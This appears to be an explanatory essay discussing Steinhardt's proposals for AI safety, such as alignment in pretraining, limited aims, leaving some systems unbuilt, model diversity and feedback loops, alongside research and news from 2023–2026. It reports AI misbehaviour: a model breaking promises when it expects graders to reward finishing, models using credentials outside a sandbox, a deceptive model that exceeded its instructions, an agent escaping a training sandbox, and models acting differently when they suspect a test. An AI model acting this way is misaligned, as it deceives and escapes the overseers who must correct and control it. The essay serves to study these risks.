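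The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that a version from late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late model's honesty depended heavily on what it thought would score well. Strict grading would make such a model look honest, but it might stay honest only while it expected to be graded.

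### Starting from a small safe system

Steinhardt applies Gall's maxim, which is about size, to the stages of training. He doesn't expect fine-tuning to fix a pretrained model that has unsafe goals, so he wants developers to design the model to become safer as it develops, for instance by seeking out reliable human feedback.

Steinhardt advises developers to pretrain a model mainly to predict text and follow instructions, and to wait until fine-tuning to introduce tools and interaction with the outside world, because a model that learns early to act on the world is more likely to form goals about it. He also advises using pretraining to build habits of self-correction. The model would practice accepting shutdown and giving up power in many different scenarios, and would learn to notice when it might be doing something bad and tell people.

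The essay cites one early attempt, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), by Tomasz Korbak and colleagues. They worked with small models and three kinds of unwanted text: offensive language, personal information and badly formatted code. Their most successful method automatically scored the training text and labeled each piece good or bad. The model still learned from the bad text, but it also learned to tell the two apart, so after training the researchers could ask for only the good kind. This reduced unwanted output by up to tenfold. Teaching the distinction during pretraining also worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same feedback.

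In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Jiaming Ji and colleagues offered a reason why later correction might not last. Pretraining uses vastly more data than fine-tuning, and they argued that further training disturbs what a model learned from the smaller dataset much more than what it learned from the larger one. In their experiments, aligned models tended to drift back toward their pretrained behavior. Models that had received more training in good behavior also deteriorated faster when then trained on bad examples. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. This is good evidence that fine-tuned alignment is fragile under further training, but weaker evidence that it fails without further training.

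More recent work has tried to build alignment into pretraining. Pratyush Maini and colleagues filtered and rewrote unsafe web text for *Safety Pretraining* (2025), and the success rate of attempts to extract harmful answers fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues varied the documents about AI in the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Adding documents in which AI systems behaved well reduced the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about misbehaving AI raised it. Later training narrowed these differences but did not erase them, which suggests that a better starting point has some lasting benefit.

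The evidence gives Steinhardt less support on whether a bad starting point is beyond repair. The OpenAI researchers who studied emergent misalignment undid it with a few hundred examples, although fine-tuning had also caused it. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an early method that, in controlled tests, made models less likely to pretend to be aligned while pursuing something else. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, in which AI research agents reduced ten known failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

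Larger models have improved too. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 on a test in which Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed computing environment they were supposed to stay inside. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%. The fault was therefore not permanent in this line of models, but fine-tuning alone may not explain the improvement, because the two models may also differ in their pretraining.

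Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicions of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, so it may behave better in the sandbox than elsewhere. Anthropic has urged similar caution about its own audits, because a model may act differently once it recognizes an evaluation, and a scenario tuned to one model may not provoke the same behavior in another. Højmark and colleagues' findings make this concern more serious, because if a model mainly pursues what graders reward, training against a fault may teach it only that graders penalize the fault in situations of that kind.

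Their results also complicate the advice about the order of training. The o3 versions became more attentive to the grader during reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Training a system to act only at a later stage, as Steinhardt recommends, may keep some goals out of the initial system, but extensive later training can add new ones. A system that is safe when small may therefore become unsafe as it grows, if growth changes its goals.

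Repair also requires someone to recognize the fault. The automated researchers reduced failures that people already knew how to measure. Another reader on LessWrong objected that high-quality oversight is impossible once a model is much more capable than its overseers, so good oversight can only delay the model's departure from what people want. This objection applies to sharp cliffs as much as to fine-tuning.

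The objection is too strong when the gap in ability is modest, because judging an answer can be easier than producing one. In *RLSR* (2025), GPT-4o judged the work of a model that scored 50% on a benchmark of integrals where GPT-4o scored 42%, and the stronger model still improved substantially. But mathematics is an unusually favorable case, and an eight-point gap is small. The objection depends on whether models' ability to exploit their judges will grow faster than the judges' ability to notice, which nobody yet knows.

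### Limited aims

Financial regulators limit banks' exposure to certain risks so that one bad bank can't do too much damage. Steinhardt suggests giving AI systems similar limits. Developers would train a model on a variety of goals and teach it to stop pursuing each one after a certain point, hoping it would learn to limit its aims in general. A model with limited aims would also be less likely to get caught in a positive feedback loop.

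A bank's limits come from outside, and a regulator can inspect the accounts and punish a breach even if the bankers object. Steinhardt's proposal instead puts the limit inside the model, where it works only if the model has learned the general lesson.

His October 2023 account of drives explains why he thought this possible. Some drives are self-limiting, such as thirst, which fades once a person has had enough to drink. Fear and ambition can lack such a limit, and a person with a pathological fear may go to extreme lengths to feel safe, including gathering money and power for protection. Steinhardt expected varied training to produce mostly self-limiting drives, with the exceptions already described. He thought adding a rule to an unlimited drive would not be enough. For example, a very capable system built to maximize a company's profit and told to obey the law would keep looking for ways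 around the law.

Limits are also hard to specify. Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a system with a finite target may still have reason to keep working forever. Suppose it scores 1 if it has made at least a hundred paperclips and 0 otherwise. Once it is 99% sure that it has made them, it can still gain by counting again, making spares or building better instruments to check. Steinhardt's version partly avoids this, because he would train the model itself to stop, rather than capping its score. But the model might still stop only where it expects a grader to reward stopping, which is the problem that Højmark and colleagues measured.

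Researchers have rarely tested limited aims directly, and the closest work is about shutdown. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't finish its task afterwards. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed training agents that don't care whether a run is short or long, but still prefer to do well within a run of any given length. Such an agent would have no reason to give anything up to delay its shutdown.

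Thornley and colleagues tried this in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024). Their agents collected coins on small grids and could press a button that postponed the end of the run. Each agent played the same grid several times without remembering its earlier attempts, and earned less whenever it repeated a run length. Its best policy was therefore to choose randomly between short and long runs and collect as many coins as it could in either case. The agents learned to do almost exactly that, while agents trained with an ordinary reward consistently favored one length.

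The experiment shows that a training signal can remove an agent's preference for staying on without making the agent useless. However, coin-collecting agents are very different from language models. Indifference to shutdown also doesn't limit an agent's aim, so the agent may still pursue its goal without restraint until someone turns it off.

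## What the essay implies for deployment and governance

For governance, Steinhardt recommends leaving some systems unbuilt, keeping AI systems diverse, and avoiding positive feedback loops. He explains each recommendation only briefly and does not propose any law, regulator or other institution. Other researchers have since developed the same comparison between AI and other complex systems into advice for governments.

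### Leaving some systems unbuilt

Steinhardt takes this idea from synthetic biology, where researchers accept that they should not make certain organisms, or should make them only with a strong justification and safeguards. Many of these organisms, such as engineered viruses, copy themselves or evolve quickly. He wrote in 2023 that machine learning had no such culture and should develop one.

A clear case came 20 months later in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (December 2024), in which Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists called on researchers not to create mirror bacteria. Living things build proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and DNA from "right-handed" sugars, and a mirror bacterium would do the reverse. Immune systems recognize germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might evade them and spread through people, animals and plants. Adamala had worked toward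 a mirror cell herself. She and her co-authors thought making a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and they asked funders not to support the work unless compelling evidence showed it to be safe. They did not object to research on single mirror molecules, which could become long-lasting drugs.

That call was easier to make than an equivalent one for AI, because mirror bacteria have a precise definition and no company was selling them. A dangerous AI model may come out of the same training as a useful one, which companies compete to build.

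AI companies have so far shown restraint mainly at the point of release. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained that the model was highly deceptive and went beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). But OpenAI had already built the model, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI has also gone ahead with a model it considered dangerous. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, it rated Astra as its first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability and planned to release it with stronger safeguards. That fits the weaker half of the rule in synthetic biology, which allows a dangerous system if the precautions are good enough.

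The Chinese laboratory Moonshot came closer to leaving a capability unbuilt. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that the company had removed cyberattack material from the model's training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored only 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the gain. The rest came with the model's other improvements. Moonshot published the weights in November, so other people can now train the model on the missing material.

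Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, but Anthropic responded that this would not make a model safe. Withholding a model from release does not prevent harm during development, and OpenAI already had evidence of this risk. It suspended work on its strongest models in September after an AI agent broke out of a training sandbox, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

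Company leaders accept limits in principle. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote on 30 November that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control by building it. They asked AI laboratories to agree on capability limits but, as Constantin points out, did not say where to set the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. On the same day, Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a halt or pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the technology has great benefits, though he said Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible. Both companies have accepted delays and conditions, much less than the biologists asked for.

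### Diversity

Developers tend to deploy many copies of one model, or many models fine-tuned from the same base. Steinhardt argues that greater variety would be safer. If a model acquired an unwanted goal, other AI systems might act to stop it, but only if they did not share it. Variety would also counter algorithmic monoculture, in which many people rely on the same or similar models and so suffer the same failures at once.

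Companies may not create this variety on their own. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, whom Steinhardt cites, showed why in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of applicants. Each can use its own recruiters or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's recruiters. Each firm can have good reason to pick the algorithm, but if both do, they make the same mistakes and together can end up with worse employees than if both had used their less accurate recruiters.

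The value of a second model as a check depends on how often it fails in the same cases as the first. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, only 1% of dangerous actions will get past both. If the second monitor misses half of what the first one misses, that figure rises to 5%, and if it misses everything the first one misses, it adds nothing.

Models from different companies are less independent than they look. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models with the same developer or a similar design had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models made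 similar errors even when their developers and designs differed.

Shashwat Goel and colleagues found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for differences in accuracy. When a strong model learned from a weaker one's answers, it improved more if the two made different mistakes. These results support Steinhardt's view that differences between models are valuable, but suggest that those differences are shrinking as models improve. But the results concern mistakes on test questions, and two models can make the same mistakes without sharing a goal.

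Feedback may make the problem worse. Steinhardt suggests that if AI assistants make one style of writing easier than others, that style could come to dominate, especially if later models train on the resulting text. Errors could spread between models in the same way.

Steinhardt also mentions an argument against diversity, from Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection needs only variation, some form of copying, and differences in how widely each variant spreads. AI systems could meet all three conditions, because companies will copy whichever ones succeed. If deception or acquiring power helps a system succeed, those behaviors could spread even though no developer wants them. More varied goals give this process more to select from, so the population of AI systems could end up with worse goals than most of its members started with.

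The two arguments are compatible if they concern different kinds of variety. A monitor is more useful if it has different blind spots from the model it watches, but it does not need to compete with that model for customers or resources.

Paliskara and colleagues tested something close to this competition in *Worse Together* (November 2026). In four simulated settings with shared resources, groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. This supports Hendrycks's concern about competition, although the study compared ways of assigning agents to users and did not simulate selection over time. But using a single agent for everyone would bring back the risks of monoculture.

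Even agents working on the same job do not reliably check one another. In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues investigated why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. Group chats and mutual critique did not reliably help, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes AI systems will act as checks and balances. Naming one agent as safety lead did help, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. The failure came from interactions within the group, as Steinhardt's comparison would suggest, but simple management measures reduced it.

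### Positive feedback loops

Steinhardt warns that an unchecked positive feedback loop, such as a model learning to improve itself, can make a system "explode destructively". In-context reward hacking is a small example of such a loop around a deployed model. AI research could be a much larger one, if better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

Not every positive loop explodes. Suppose that each unit of progress in AI makes possible a further *g* units. The total is then

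1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + … = 1/(1 − *g*), as long as *g* is less than 1.

If *g* is 0.5, the loop doubles the original progress and then stops. If *g* is 0.9, it multiplies the original progress by 10, and at 0.95 by 20. At 1 or above, the total grows without limit. A small error in estimating *g* therefore matters much more when *g* is close to 1 than when the loop is weak.

AI already contributes a good deal to AI research. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave models eight open-ended research tasks. The models designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran every experiment. Claude Opus 5.5 used its computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as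 Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has said it meets its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

These findings show that the loop exists, but they do not establish the value of *g*. Choosing experiments is only one part of research, and AI companies also need chips, electricity and time to train models. Jared Kaplan, who suggested limited aims to Steinhardt and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have recently contributed the most to growth in capabilities. That makes the loop more worrying, because AI can help to find such algorithms. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a shortage of it could limit the loop.

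In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. His November essay proposes a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI. Anthropic now voluntarily waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. It also postponed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment.

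A fixed waiting period slows the feedback loop between model generations but doesn't weaken it. If a new generation took 90 days, waiting another 14 would lengthen each cycle by about 16%, but each generation could still contribute as much to the next. The main benefit is that people have more time to find a fault before the model influences its successors. Constantin reports that Amodei regards the waiting period as an experiment and might lengthen it.

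Competition between companies creates another feedback loop, since one company's progress gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Amodei hopes to use the same mechanism for good through a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy each other's safety practices to attract staff and customers. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also accelerates the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he thinks the safety gains don't justify the faster race. A single company can't solve this by slowing down, because its rivals may overtake it, and this is the best argument for rules that bind all of them.

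### Acting on incomplete evidence

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, make a parallel but separate argument about regulation. Steinhardt focuses on the network and how to train it, whereas they also apply complexity theory to the institutions, markets and infrastructure around it. They think regulators should be able to act early and on a large scale, should keep adapting their rules, and should sometimes act before the evidence is complete.

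An intervention can become less effective while officials wait for better evidence. Closing borders, for example, does the most good early in a pandemic, when officials know least about the disease, and may achieve little by the time they know more. Kolt and colleagues expect responses to some AI failures to follow the same pattern. They also doubt that people can inspect AI systems by hand at the scale required, so they accept that automated oversight may become necessary despite its shortcomings. One shortcoming, according to the work on correlated errors, is that an automated overseer may miss the faults it shares with the model it oversees.

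On adaptation, they prefer open-ended standards to detailed rules that try to foresee every case. But flexibility also lets governments weaken rules quickly. One of their examples is the American executive order on AI of October 2023, which the next president revoked in January 2025. They expected the European Union's AI Act to be difficult to amend, but the EU had amended it by July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the amendment tightened the Act by banning apps that make fake nude images and loosened it by postponing its duties for high-risk systems.

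The argument for acting on incomplete evidence is that if harm spreads through connected systems, each delay multiplies it, while the cost of precautions often grows at a steady rate. Suppose a fault does one unit of damage now and the damage doubles every week, while a safeguard costs one unit a week. Waiting ten weeks for better evidence would save 10 units but allow 1,023 units of additional damage if the fault is real. The safeguard is therefore worth having if there is more than about a 1% chance that the fault is real. If the damage grew by only one unit a week, the safeguard would break even only if the fault were certain.

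Kolt and colleagues argue that a cost-benefit test can favor precaution when harm multiplies. They are answering the standard objection to the precautionary principle, which is that it fails such a test because it gives up the gains from a new technology to avoid harms that may never happen. Their argument is right for faults that spread, but it does not justify precaution everywhere. Benefits can also compound, as when one medical discovery leads to others, and delay then gives up more than the sum of the separate benefits. They would look at how closely an AI system is connected to others, and they consider systems in closed environments less dangerous. They leave thresholds for particular cases to later work.

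OpenAI's proposal for capability limits illustrates how hard that will be. The company favors measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next words an average log-probability of *L*, its perplexity is e^(−*L*). A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Perplexity tends to fall smoothly as models grow, so it is convenient for a rule. But Kolt and colleagues point out that people cannot infer from smooth progress in prediction which practical abilities a model will gain. Altman and Brockman partly allow for this by tying the first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do, which requires good tools.

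### Transluce

Steinhardt has worked on such tools since he co-founded Transluce. The founders' letter, which he posted on 23 October 2024, describes AI systems as complex and difficult to understand. The founders argue that people need AI tools because they cannot read through enough of a model's data, behavior and internal activity by hand. They emphasize this problem of scale and do not rest their case on a comparison with ecosystems or markets. They also want the tools to be open so that outsiders can check them. In March 2025 Transluce introduced Docent, which helps people search long records of what AI agents did and find patterns such as cheating.

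Transluce now also examines models from inside a company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November 2026, lists Transluce, Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire as the four outside organizations that will evaluate the alignment of OpenAI's models and the company's safeguards and monitoring systems. Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators like these, who could give regulators the up-to-date information that adaptive rules depend on.
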